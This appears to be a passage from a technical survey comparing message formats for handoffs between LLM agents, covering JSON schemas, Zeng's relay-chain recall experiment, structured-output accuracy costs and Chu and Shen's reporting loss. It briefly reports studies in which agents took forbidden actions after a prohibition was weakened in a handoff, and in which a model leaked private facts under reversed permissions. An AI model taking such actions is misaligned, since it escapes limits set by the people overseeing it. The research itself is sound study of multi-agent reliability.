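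In the nearest evidence, Yang and colleagues found that models misread the intended task less often when the wording of messages was repaired. One likely cause of error was that a message didn't state what kind of answer the sender expected. A performative such as "ask-one" partly states this. But the repairs changed ordinary prose in several ways, so we can't attribute the improvement to labels.

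Yang and colleagues classify errors by separating the task the sender intends, the task the receiver infers and the action the receiver takes, which would suit a test of performatives. If the scheduler treats an order as a report and books nothing, it has inferred the wrong task, but if it tries to book Ana and picks the wrong day, it has inferred the right task and carried it out badly. A performative should reduce the first kind of error and have little effect on the second, so a test that counted only finished tasks could fail to show its benefit.

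A fair test would give agents the same messages in three versions: one with no stated purpose, one with a performative, and one with the purpose stated in plain English. If the last two did equally well, the benefit would come from stating the purpose, not from the formal label. The test should also include messages relayed through several agents, because a label might survive better than a sentence that each agent can rephrase. Some labels should be wrong, because a receiver that relies on them could act on a report that the sender mislabelled as a request.

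## Putting information in fixed fields

A performative puts a message's purpose in a fixed field, and a schema can do the same for its facts. Zeng's experiment is the most direct test of how message formats work along a chain of agents. In that experiment, fixed fields both lost facts and protected them. Which effect was larger depended on the model and the number of hops.

### What a schema can check

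Suppose an agent that tests databases has to tell the planner how the check of migration M-7 went. The designer could set rules for its report in JSON Schema, a common notation for this purpose:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["object", "status", "missing_records"],
  "properties": {
    "object": { "type": "string" },
    "status": { "enum": ["verified", "failed"] },
    "missing_records": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 }
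  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The report must have all three fields and no others. The status must be one of two words, and the number of missing records must be a whole number, zero or higher. A program would therefore reject a report that has no status, has the status "mostly fine", or has "a few" as the number of missing records. In free prose, such a report would reach the planner, which would have to notice the problem itself.

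Schemas differ in how much of a message they cover. Sander and colleagues contrast a tool that requires a fixed set of typed variables with an agent that accepts a single piece of text, whose only limit may be its length. The sample format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lies in between. Every message needs a sender, a receiver, a conversation identifier and one of eight performatives, but the content field holds ordinary language.

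### A valid message that misleads

Now suppose the testing agent sends this report:

```
{
  "object": "M-7",
  "status": "verified",
  "missing_records": 0
}
```

The message satisfies every rule. The agent took the zero in "missing_records" from the log of the copying program, which had detected no skipped records. The planner takes the field to mean the number of customers absent from the new database, which is actually 400. The planner therefore closes the job, and the firm keeps using the damaged database.

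The schema guaranteed a whole number, but not that the number was right or that both agents meant the same thing by "missing". The designer could attach a definition to the field, which would help if both agents followed it, but the schema would still accept a wrong count.

Similar messages appear in experiments. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, each handoff had a text, a recommended action and status fields. In one example, a reviewer found that nobody could send a document until a security review approved it. The handoff still mentioned the approval, but described it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent asked to send the document.

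*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a field that listed who was allowed to see each private fact. When the lists were correct, GPT-5-mini revealed private facts to the wrong audience in none of 48 outputs. When the researchers reversed the permissions, leaving the field otherwise unchanged and still readable, the model did so in 44 of 48, about as often as with no restriction.

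### Zeng's five formats

Zeng set up chains in which six agents took turns rewriting a brief of twelve invented facts in the same format. After the first, each agent saw only the previous message. A program generated the briefs, which were about software migrations, technical incidents and deliveries. The facts covered people's roles, quantities, deadlines and other constraints, dependencies between tasks, and prohibitions.

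The examples in the table are invented, but the rules are Zeng's.

| Format | Rule | How one fact might look |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | None | Ana is looking after M-7. |
| Precision-instructed prose | Convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word | Ana is responsible for M-7. |
| JSON | Six fixed keys: title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies, prohibitions | "people": {"responsible": "Ana"} |
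| Triples | One line per fact, with a subject, a relation and an object | M-7, responsible, Ana |
| Key-value lines | One line per fact, under a key that the agent makes up | m7_responsible: Ana |

To score a message, Zeng had a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, read it and answer twelve questions, one for each fact. A program then compared the answers with the facts used to generate the brief, and recall is the share of answers that were right. A program also counted how many facts still appeared in their exact original wording. This second measure needs no model but penalizes harmless rephrasing.

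DeepSeek-v4-flash also wrote the messages in the strong-model chains. The other chains used the small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Zeng ran on a single graphics card. The table shows recall for the 50 briefs that both models relayed. Zeng reports some of the small model's figures only as differences from other figures, so a few entries are calculated from those differences.

| Format | Strong model, hop 6 | Small model, hop 1 | Small model, hop 6 | Small model, points lost from hop 1 to 6 |
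|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-instructed prose | 100.0% | 96.2% | 81.7% | 14.5 |
| JSON | 99.7% | 80.0% | 75.3% | 4.7 |
| Key-value lines | 97.7% | 76.5% | 62.3% | 14.2 |
| Triples | 98.5% | 81.9% | 61.2% | 20.7 |
| Free prose | 99.8% | – | – | 21.8 |

For free prose with the small model, Zeng reports only the loss. The exact-wording score fell from 87.3% to 70.7% for free prose and from 84.2% to 80.0% for JSON.

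### With a strong model, the format hardly mattered

Over the full set of 100 briefs, the strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. It lost facts mostly at the first hop. With key-value lines, for example, it kept about 97.3% after the first hop and stayed at that level. Free prose was the only format that kept losing facts after that, and the loss was only 0.4 percentage points.

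Prose written under a single instruction to be precise kept every fact after six hops, and JSON kept 99.8%. The instruction therefore preserved facts as well as a schema did, with 26% fewer tokens per message (143 versus 194). The model also wrote hidden reasoning before each message, averaging 139 tokens for the prose and 574 for JSON. With that reasoning included, the prose took about 63% fewer tokens.

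Agents at work usually do more than copy messages. In another test with 60 briefs, each agent first had to explain which item in the handoff was most urgent, and a program removed the explanation before passing the message on. The agents wrote 24 to 53% more text, but recall after six hops changed by no more than 0.4 points in any format. Zeng didn't repeat this test with the small model, whose recall could have fallen much further.

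A second strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro, showed much the same pattern when measured by exact wording. JSON ended at 99.5% or more, as did prose written under instructions to be precise, while free prose fell from 96.4% to 95.1%. This run stopped early, with 66 to 76 complete chains per format.

### Why the ranking changed along the chain

With the small model, JSON ranked fourth of the five formats after the first hop and second after the sixth. Two kinds of loss explain the change.

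Encoding loses information at the first hop. To write JSON, the small model had to take sentences apart, decide which of the six keys each fact belonged under, and match each value to the right label. When it was told to write precise prose instead, it could stay close to the brief's sentences.

Drift is the further change that occurs as later agents rewrite the message. An agent that receives JSON and has to produce JSON can keep every fact in the same field, while an agent that rewrites prose composes new sentences and may attach a number to the wrong thing in any of them.

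A simple formula combines the two. If $R_1$ is the recall after the first hop and $s$ is the share of the remaining facts that survives each later hop, the recall after $n$ hops is

$$R_n = R_1 \, s^{\,n-1}$$

Zeng's figures give an $s$ of about 0.988 for JSON and 0.968 for precision-instructed prose. The prose starts 16 points ahead, but its lead shrinks to 6 points by the sixth hop. At these rates, JSON would overtake it around the tenth hop. Zeng estimates nine or ten hops but warns that no chain in the experiment was that long. The 6-point lead is also uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from 1 point behind to 13 points ahead.

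JSON's low drift does not seem to come from the first hop removing all the hard-to-copy facts and leaving only easy ones. Key-value lines lost at least as much at the first hop and then drifted three times as far as JSON. Of the facts that were right after the first hop, 94% were still right at the end in JSON, against 74 to 85% in the other formats.

Structure alone doesn't prevent drift. Triples are highly structured, and they drifted about as much as free prose. Zeng suggests that fixed keys limit drift because they give each fact a permanent place, while agents that make up their own keys can also change them. This is plausible but unproven. JSON also groups facts in nested sections and is very common in training data. The experiment tested only one fixed schema, so it can't show which of these helped.

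Only 1% of the small model's JSON messages were invalid, so a syntax check would have passed nearly all of them, even though 20 to 25% of the facts in them were missing or wrong. Zeng's schema also put several facts under one key, so a message could lose a port number and still have a "quantities" section. A schema with a required field for every fact would expose such omissions, though not wrong values.

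Zeng advises choosing a format to suit the weakest agent in the chain, and suggests having a strong model put the brief into JSON once so that small models only have to copy it. Zeng predicts that this would avoid most of the encoding loss and keep drift low if the two effects are separate, but didn't test it.

### The planted error

Low drift is an advantage only if the message is right. In a planted-error test, Zeng split 164 of the small model's 200 chains after the third hop and continued each in two versions, one with the owner's true name and one with a false name. The other 36 could not be split this way because the true name had already disappeared.

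The false name usually survived to the end. Prose written under instructions to be precise kept it most often, in 100% of chains. Key-value lines kept it least often, in 83%, but only because they lost more information of every kind. True names survived about as often in the unaltered versions, at 86 to 100%. When the strong model read the last message and had to name the owner, it gave the false name in 76 to 86% of chains.

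The error didn't visibly damage the other eleven facts in any format. The 95% interval rules out any damage in JSON, but in free prose it is consistent with damage of up to 13 points. An owner's name is also an easy case, because nothing else in the brief depended on it. If an agent had received M-6 instead of M-7, it might have changed the database name and port to match.

No format could have fixed this error, because nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was.

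### Redundancy and checks against the source

The message can include part of that information. If the handoff gave Ana's staff number as well as her name, a program with a staff list could detect a mismatch, as it could with a weekday and a date. A third item, such as her email address, would usually show which of the two was wrong. Repeating the name three times would be much weaker protection. Zeng replaced every occurrence, and an agent that misreads a name may well do the same.

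Like a readback, redundancy can't catch an error that the sender made before writing the message. That takes a comparison with the source.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, researchers gave each of 64 weakened handoffs to two agents, which carried out a forbidden action in 85.2% of cases. The researchers then restored four items from the original record: the label saying that work had to stop, the missing condition, the person who could give approval, and a safe alternative. No agent took a forbidden action after that, but when the researchers restored everything except the stop label, agents still did so in 7.0% of cases.

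In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, agents took turns exploring small simulated worlds with hidden rules, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less this way than a single agent with its full history. Requiring a structured ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open changed little. But when the writers could consult the records of all earlier turns instead of just the last note and their own turn, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. The agents had to work out the knowledge in these notes, so the result may not hold for facts they only have to copy.

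A program can do some of the checking. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one agent turn a user's request into a list of requirements for the other agents. For each requirement, the agent had to quote the request word for word and add a version that a program could test, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. The program rejected any requirement whose quotation wasn't in the request, and later tested the team's decision against the remaining ones.

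With Qwen3-8B and no attacker, 56.2% of decisions broke a requirement when the agents used plain JSON, compared with 14.6% when they used this check. Most of the improvement came from refusing to decide, which happened in more than a third of runs, and the share of correct decisions hardly rose. Quoting a sentence exactly did not guarantee that the agent understood it, and the agent could still write the wrong test for it. When the researchers supplied correct tests, no decision broke a requirement. With two other models, the check seemed to do slightly worse than plain JSON, with 11.1% of decisions breaking a requirement instead of 2.8% for one model, and 16.7% instead of 8.3% for the other.

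### How far Zeng's results reach

The briefs were short English texts made from templates, each containing twelve facts. Real handoffs contain more filler and doubt, and a remark like "Ben distrusts the backup" doesn't fit easily under any of the six keys. Zeng's keys also matched the kinds of fact in the briefs, and even included a section for prohibitions. The experiment therefore doesn't test an important weakness of schemas, that a designer may not have foreseen what a sender needs to say.

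The two main models differ in maker, size and technical setup, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ability. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is also far weaker than those that usually plan or write code, though developers do use small models for simple steps in a chain. Every agent had instructions to pass on everything, and chains that select or transform content can lose far more information, even with good models.

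A smaller weakness in the scoring is that the strong model never answered the questions from the original briefs, so some of the apparent encoding loss could come from its trouble reading a format. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because the count of exact wording also showed large first-hop losses for JSON and key-value lines.

### Other tests of message format

Several other studies compare structured messages with prose, but most of them also change something else. In *Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically*, Wang, Moriyama and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o agents separate fields for the message, the background and intermediate results. On exam questions in three subjects, the agents averaged 87.2%, compared with 84.4% when they exchanged ordinary text. These averages count each subject equally, although one had about 900 questions and the others about 100 each. If every question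 counts equally, the gain falls from 2.8 points to about 1.4.

The researchers also removed fields one at a time, and accuracy fell to 78.3% without the background field. But removing a field also removes its content, so this result shows that agents need background information but not that they need a separate field for it. Oddly, accuracy was higher, at 82.3%, when both the background and the intermediate results were removed. The study scored only final answers and doesn't isolate the effect of format.

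In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided the evidence for 300 questions between two agents. The agents either talked freely or used separate message types for asking, sharing evidence and answering. With the message types, all five models tested scored higher and used 45 to 73% fewer tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest, gained 7.4 points on a 100-point scale, and DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 0.8. But the message types work much like performatives and came with rules about how the exchange should proceed, so the gain can't be credited to the fields.

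*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. It kept the tasks, the team and the roles the same and had agents running on Qwen3.5-9B write free prose, prose under set headings, or JSON. Average scores on factual questions and programming problems were 21.1%, 18.6% and 17.9%, respectively. Much of this drop may come from writing in a required format, or from chance, rather than from communication between agents. In one of the four team arrangements, the agents never exchanged messages. They answered separately and a majority vote decided, yet the average still fell by 5 points from free prose to JSON, compared with less than 3 in the other three arrangements.

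Bai and Shi then had a program improve each agent's instructions by trial and error. JSON gained the most, 4.3 points with one method and 6.3 with another, while free prose gained 1.6 and 0.1. Free prose still scored slightly higher with the first method, but JSON scored higher with the second. A comparison of formats can therefore depend on how well the instructions suit each format.

*Facts Without Rules* is closer to Zeng's first hop because it measured what survived in the message itself. Agents summarized short conversations that contained both facts and limits on their use, such as "for the coordinator only" or "not confirmed". Nearly all the ordinary facts survived in every format. The table shows how well the limits survived. A score of 100 means all of them kept their full force.

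| Format of the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 97.6 | 78.1 |
| Free prose with a length limit | 91.6 | 88.5 |
| Prose with an instruction to keep the limits | 95.9 | 94.9 |
| Template with separate sections | 98.4 | 94.9 |
| Typed schema | 93.8 | 83.4 |

Agents lost more of these limits with the schema than with a plain instruction, even though the schema had a field for them. This agrees with Zeng's finding that precise instructions work better than JSON at the first hop, though each figure is based on only 36 handoffs.

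*Handoff Debt* (2026) found that free-form summaries were competitive with structured notes in several conditions when coding agents took over unfinished work. The structured notes were easier to inspect and reuse because they always recorded what had changed, what remained uncertain and what might need undoing.

Evidence on drift from outside Zeng's experiment is more limited. Chen, Zhu and colleagues added an extra agent that shortened each handoff to 120 words or fewer while keeping its format. With free prose, the share of decisions that broke a requirement rose from 62.5% to 75.0%. With JSON, it stayed at 56.2%. This is what one would expect from Zeng's results, but the increase was 6 of 48 tasks, and the chain had only one extra handoff.

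## What a required format costs and leaves out

A required format can make a message worse in two ways. The sender may reason or write less well while it fills in the fields, or the fields may have no place for something the receiver needs. A stronger model can reduce the first problem, but it can't make up for a missing field.

### How the dispute over reasoning began

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary text with JSON and two similar formats on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were solving school mathematics problems, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects that change places. In the structured versions, the model had to put its reasoning in one field and its answer in another. Each model received nine versions of the prompt, because small changes in wording can change the score.

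The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that four models solved.

| Model | Ordinary text | JSON, any fields | JSON, set fields | JSON replies a program couldn't read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 |

Requiring JSON alone did little harm to the scores of three of the four models. The large losses came when the prompt also specified the fields. Unreadable replies could explain nearly all of Claude's drop, but GPT-3.5 produced almost no unreadable replies and still lost 27 points.

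The order of the fields explains one of the worst results. In JSON mode, which makes a model produce valid JSON, GPT-3.5 solved 1.8% of the letter puzzles, compared with 56.7% in ordinary text. It put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply. Because a model writes from beginning to end, it gave its answer before doing any reasoning.

Structure often helped with classification. When Gemini had to choose among 49 diagnoses, it was right in 41.6% of cases when answering in ordinary text, 60.3% in JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by narrowing the range of possible answers. If so, a schema may help an agent that only has to choose between "verified" and "failed" but hinder one that has to work out a schedule as it fills in the fields.

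### Replies and retests

In the first reply, *Say What You Mean*, written for the structured-output software company .txt, Kurt blamed the prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, listing the fields or mentioning JSON. With prompts that described the fields and gave an example, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher with structured output than without it on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%).

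That result came from one small model, and .txt has a commercial interest in it. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed it for Llama and then tested GPT-4o-mini with similarly repaired prompts. Structure made little difference on the mathematics and letter tasks, but on the task with moving objects, enforcing the format lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 89.8%, and from 92.7% to 65.9% when the prompt also contained three worked examples. Poor prompts therefore explain some of the original losses, but probably not all.

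Researchers later tried to separate the possible causes. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues criticized earlier comparisons for weak controls. They used causal inference, a set of statistical methods for telling causes from associations. According to Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), they found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

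In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Enforcement uses constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any token that would break the format. Accuracy fell on average for all six open-weight models in the study. The request alone lowered accuracy by about 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by about 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92% but did not improve accuracy.

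Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) did not score lower on average when a format was only requested in the prompt. But when GPT-5.4 nano was forced to write XML, its score on competition mathematics fell by 59 points, because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Lee and colleagues also tested writing, which is closer to what agents do when they hand off work. Asking five models for a document in LaTeX, a markup language, lowered the rated quality of their prose by 5 to 16 points. Removing the markup before the rating made little difference, so the text itself was worse.

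Fan argues that how much a required format hurts performance depends on how much spare capacity a model has for the task. In his tests on hard mathematics problems, models answered in free prose, in JSON with many fields, or in prose that covered the same points as the JSON. The last version shows how much of any drop in performance comes from the longer instructions.

| Model | Free prose | Detailed prose | JSON |
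|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of space. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies hit that limit. With four times the space, it scored 84.0%, less than 5 points below free prose. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it hardly helped, so something else must have caused its loss. The number of fields also mattered. Haiku scored 90.3% with a light schema that had one field for reasoning, but 55.3% with the full schema, which also asked for the known values, the approach and a check of every step.

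The evidence that Sonnet is unaffected is weaker than the table suggests. When Fan repeated the test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run of that experiment. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the online service, but Sonnet's scores in the other formats stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems with JSON, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

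Together, the retests support a narrower claim than the original. A prescribed format can impair reasoning when the task is hard for the model, the schema is long, or the answer comes too early, but capable recent models often lose little or nothing.

### Tool calls in ordinary language

Tool calls are the structured messages that agents write most often. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaced the usual JSON call with a plain list. The model first thinks about the request, then writes the name of every available tool followed by YES or NO, as in "Talk to a Human – YES". A simple program reads the list and runs the tools marked YES.

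The test used 16 invented messages to a music venue's customer service and 16 to a mental health assistant. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Across ten models and 6,400 trials, accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with the list. Kimi K2 improved from 40% to 90%, and GPT-5 from 86% to 92%.

These gains can't all come from the language. The list also made the model consider each tool in turn, prompted it to think first, and moved the choice of tools into a separate step. The list is also a fixed format, though it uses words and line breaks instead of brackets. The tools in the test took no inputs, whereas a call to roll back a migration would have to name M-7. Johnson and colleagues didn't test whether a model writes such details more reliably in prose.

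Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with 14 models and found a smaller gain, from 47.4% with structured calls to 62.3% with the list. Structured calls produced 755 errors, compared with 51 for the list, but 627 of them came from two models. One of these, Mistral 7B, had no built-in support for tool calls. The other twelve models gained about 8.5 points on average. GPT-5 did about equally well both ways, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with structured calls (82.1% against 48.3%), though the data for Gemini were incomplete.

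Claude Sonnet 4 got 85% of structured calls right in the original study and 19% in the repetition. The scenarios and tool descriptions were the same, so much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers connected the model to the tools. A developer whose structured calls fail should therefore check the software before giving up on the format.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

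The usual remedy is to let the model reason in free text and put only the result into the format. Tam and colleagues used a second instruction to convert the finished answer, and most models then scored about the same as in ordinary text. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the two-step method raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over answering directly in the format. It improved results significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them significantly in two. Fan found that the two-step method recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

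Models that reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying get some of this benefit without a second call. Lee and colleagues found that such reasoning significantly improved results in 43 of 72 comparisons and significantly worsened them in 11, and that it didn't close the gap in writing quality. With Opus 4.7, extended reasoning reduced the difference between JSON and prose from 5.3 points to 2.3.

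The remedy can't work if the software gives the model nowhere to write its reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a tool call, it usually wrote only the tool's inputs, and its accuracy dropped from 60% to 10%. When the tool call was optional, the model rarely used it and scored 57%.

A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses fewer tokens. The model writes freely, and the software starts enforcing the format only when the model reaches its final answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens to a reply.

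Reasoning in free text before formatting therefore removes most of the loss, but these tests mostly measured whether one short answer was preserved. A handoff may contain a dozen facts, and Zeng's small model lost the most when converting text into fields. An agent could work out the right plan in free text and still omit the deadline when it fills in the schema.

### When enforcement helps

Nguyen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why enforcement by itself need not hurt. Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and would write the correct answer with probability $p$. At each token of that answer, the model gives some share of its probability to tokens the format allows. If $Z$ is the product of these shares, enforcement changes the probability of the correct answer to

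$$\frac{p}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ is never more than 1, the probability can't fall. If $p$ is 0.6 and $Z$ is 0.8, for example, it rises to 0.75. The added probability would otherwise have gone to replies that break the format.

In their experiments with open models, enforcing the format matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and requested format stayed the same. The most consistent gains came from ruling out impossible answers, for instance by allowing exactly eight letters in a puzzle with eight names. Models could still do worse when reasoning inside JSON than when reasoning freely. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% on the letter puzzles when reasoning in JSON and 92% when reasoning freely, though its JSON scores varied widely between prompts. The proof doesn't cover this loss because it assumes the reasoning is already complete.

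The proof also assumes that the format allows the correct answer. Suppose the "status" field accepts only "verified" and "failed", and Ana is halfway through her check. If the format is enforced, the agent has to choose one of two false values. Otherwise, it might write "in progress", and a program would reject the message, so somebody would notice. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, likewise found that constraints helped when they removed syntax errors and hurt when they turned a visible format error into a wrong decision in a valid format.

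### When exact probabilities convey nothing

A format can also leave out what matters even when every value in it is true. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the firm delivered. Both types are equally likely. The agents have to report the probability that the delivery matches the order.

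| Ordered | Delivered | First agent's report | Second agent's report | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| A | B | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | A | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | B | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Both agents' reports are correct every time, because neither agent knows the other's connector. But the reports are the same in all four rows, so a reader can't use them to tell a match from a mismatch. If each agent sent the name of its connector, "A" or "B", the reader could tell whether the two match.

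Chu and Shen call the damage the reporting loss. It is the difference between the best predictions a reader could make from exact probability reports and the best it could make from the underlying facts. They score predictions by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a lower score is better. If $R^*(P^*)$ is the lowest average log loss possible with the reports and $R^*(U)$ the lowest possible with the facts, the reporting loss is

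$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

The reader can do no better than 50% with the reports, which gives a log loss of $-\ln(1/2) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, but it can be certain with the connector types, which gives a log loss of zero. The reporting loss is the difference, $\ln 2$, or one bit, which is all the information in a yes-or-no question with equal odds. It corresponds to one term in Ao and colleagues' formula for chains.

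Probability reports do work when each agent has independent evidence about the same thing. Suppose a shared inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates that a machine is faulty. Three agents also have private sensors, each right 70% of the time, and two of the three indicate a fault. Each agent combines the inspection with its own sensor, and they report 87.5%, 87.5% and 56%. As odds, these are 7, 7 and 9/7 to 1. Multiplying them gives 63 to 1, but this counts the shared inspection three times. The inspection's odds are 3 to 1, so dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts and leaves 7 to 1, or 87.5%, which is what a reader with all the evidence would conclude.

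Chu and Shen ran this task with the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and the corrected calculation gave the right probability in all 32 cases. They then made the connector task harder by adding capacity and temperature requirements. The same calculation got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the specifications got all 60. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as the calculation, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible under the task's rules.

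The Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so better estimates could not have helped. In another task with nine levels of reporting loss, the formula predicted the larger model's disadvantage to within 0.02. The formula was less accurate for the smaller model because that model made mistakes with both the probabilities and the facts.

Probabilities worked well in Ao and colleagues' chain, but the first agent in that chain had seen the whole question. In the connector task, neither agent has enough information to form a useful opinion of its own.

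### Sufficiency, selection and utilization

Chu and Shen distinguish three requirements for communication. Sufficiency means the format can carry the information the decision requires. Selection means the sender picks the relevant facts, and utilization means the receiver uses them correctly. Probability reports are not sufficient for the connector task, but a team can also fail with a sufficient format.

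In their test of selection, one agent had a manual that listed, for each of 16 or 64 error codes, whether a machine needed service. Another agent knew which code the machine was showing. Messages could contain at most 64 tokens in total. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, only seven fitted, and the right one was among them in 29 of 100 cases. The other agent had to guess in the rest and got 74 right overall. When it sent the code first, the agent with the manual could send just the matching entry, and the team got all 100 right.

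The problem was that the sender didn't know the question. When every agent knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100 out of 100. A more compact notation also solved the problem, because the whole manual then fit into 64 tokens and no agent had to ask. Asking first reduced the delivered tokens from 61 to 28 for the larger model, but the agents used about 2.6 times as many tokens overall because they made three model calls instead of one.

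Length limits can lead a sender to omit necessary facts even when it knows which facts matter. In one version of the harder connector task, agents took turns sending facts within a shared limit. The first agent's share was 21 tokens, enough for its three relevant facts, but its instructions advised it to send at most two. The larger Qwen model got seven of the 60 cases wrong in this version, and each time the messages lacked a necessary fact. When given all the facts, it solved those seven as well.

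Some senders also left out the one thing they had to send. Gemma, a small model from another family, omitted the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and in 31 of these it sent an empty message, which the format allowed. Asking first therefore gave it 35 right answers, compared with 37 when the manual's holder simply sent what fitted. Gemma answered correctly in all 16 exchanges in which both the code and the right entry arrived.

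Utilization can fail even when the message is complete. For a manual with 1,024 entries, the compact notation fitted everything into about 250 tokens. The larger Qwen model received all of it, along with the code, but still looked up the wrong answer in 3 of 25 cases. With the same messages and eight times as much room for reasoning, it got all 25 right. A dense format can thus shorten the message but require the reader to use more tokens to interpret it.

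Chu and Shen's tasks are small and artificial, which lets them calculate the best possible result. They also cite HiddenBench, a test of 15 models in which teams with the evidence divided among them reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all of it. The gap shows how much accuracy can be lost when agents have to share evidence, but not whether the format, the sender or the receiver caused the loss.

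### What to check before fixing a format

Before choosing fields, a designer should write down the decision the receiver has to make. The fields are sufficient only if they let the receiver tell apart all the situations that call for different actions. A designer can test this by looking for two situations in which an honest sender would fill in the form identically but the receiver should act differently.

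The planner's schema for migration M-7 fails this test. The ban on rollbacks during the payroll run should make the scheduler book a different time, but the message would be the same with or without the ban.

Fields for conclusions are especially risky because they can omit facts the receiver needs. A testing agent that reports "confidence: 0.5" or "status: failed" has already combined its evidence with its own idea of what counts as success. The planner may need the number of missing records and the source of that count so it can combine them with information only it has. Raw facts make the message longer, but they let the receiver draw its own conclusion.

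If the sender can't tell which facts the receiver will need, the receiver should be able to ask before the sender replies, as in the support-desk test. If the full record is short, the sender can include all of it. Required fields should reject empty values, and any length limit should leave room for all the required facts and any reasoning the sender must do first.

The designer can then give the receiver complete, correct messages and see whether it decides correctly. If it doesn't, the remedy is a clearer notation, more room for reasoning or a better model, since adding fields would only give it more to misread.

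Chu and Shen could list all 64 combinations of order and product, but nobody can list every situation a real handoff might cover. So even a format that passes all these checks needs a way for agents to signal that a situation does not fit it.

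## Letting agents choose or negotiate their own format

A designer who fixes a format in advance has to foresee what agents will need to say. The designer can instead let the agents choose a format as they write, or agree on one and record it for later use. Either way, the designer has to trust the agents to choose a format that allows them to include the information the receiver needs.

### Telling models to pick a format

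In *Beyond Natural Language*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried the simplest approach, adding a prompt instruction that encouraged models to write in whatever format suited the task instead of natural language. Two agents each received part of the material for a question and took turns writing until they had an answer. The questions came from HotpotQA and WikiHop, which require facts from several passages, and NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books.

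GPT-4 wrote the first message in every conversation in the table. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words in the agents' answer match those in the correct answer.

| Test | Second agent | Tokens, prose | Tokens, chosen format | Saving | F1, prose | F1, chosen format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 345.5 | 94.3 | 72.7% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4 | 145.2 | 115.0 | 20.8% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
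| WikiHop | GPT-3.5 | 281.5 | 255.0 | 9.4% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| WikiHop | GPT-4 | 237.5 | 146.2 | 38.4% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-3.5 | 178.3 | 119.4 | 33.0% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4 | 240.7 | 141.7 | 41.1% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

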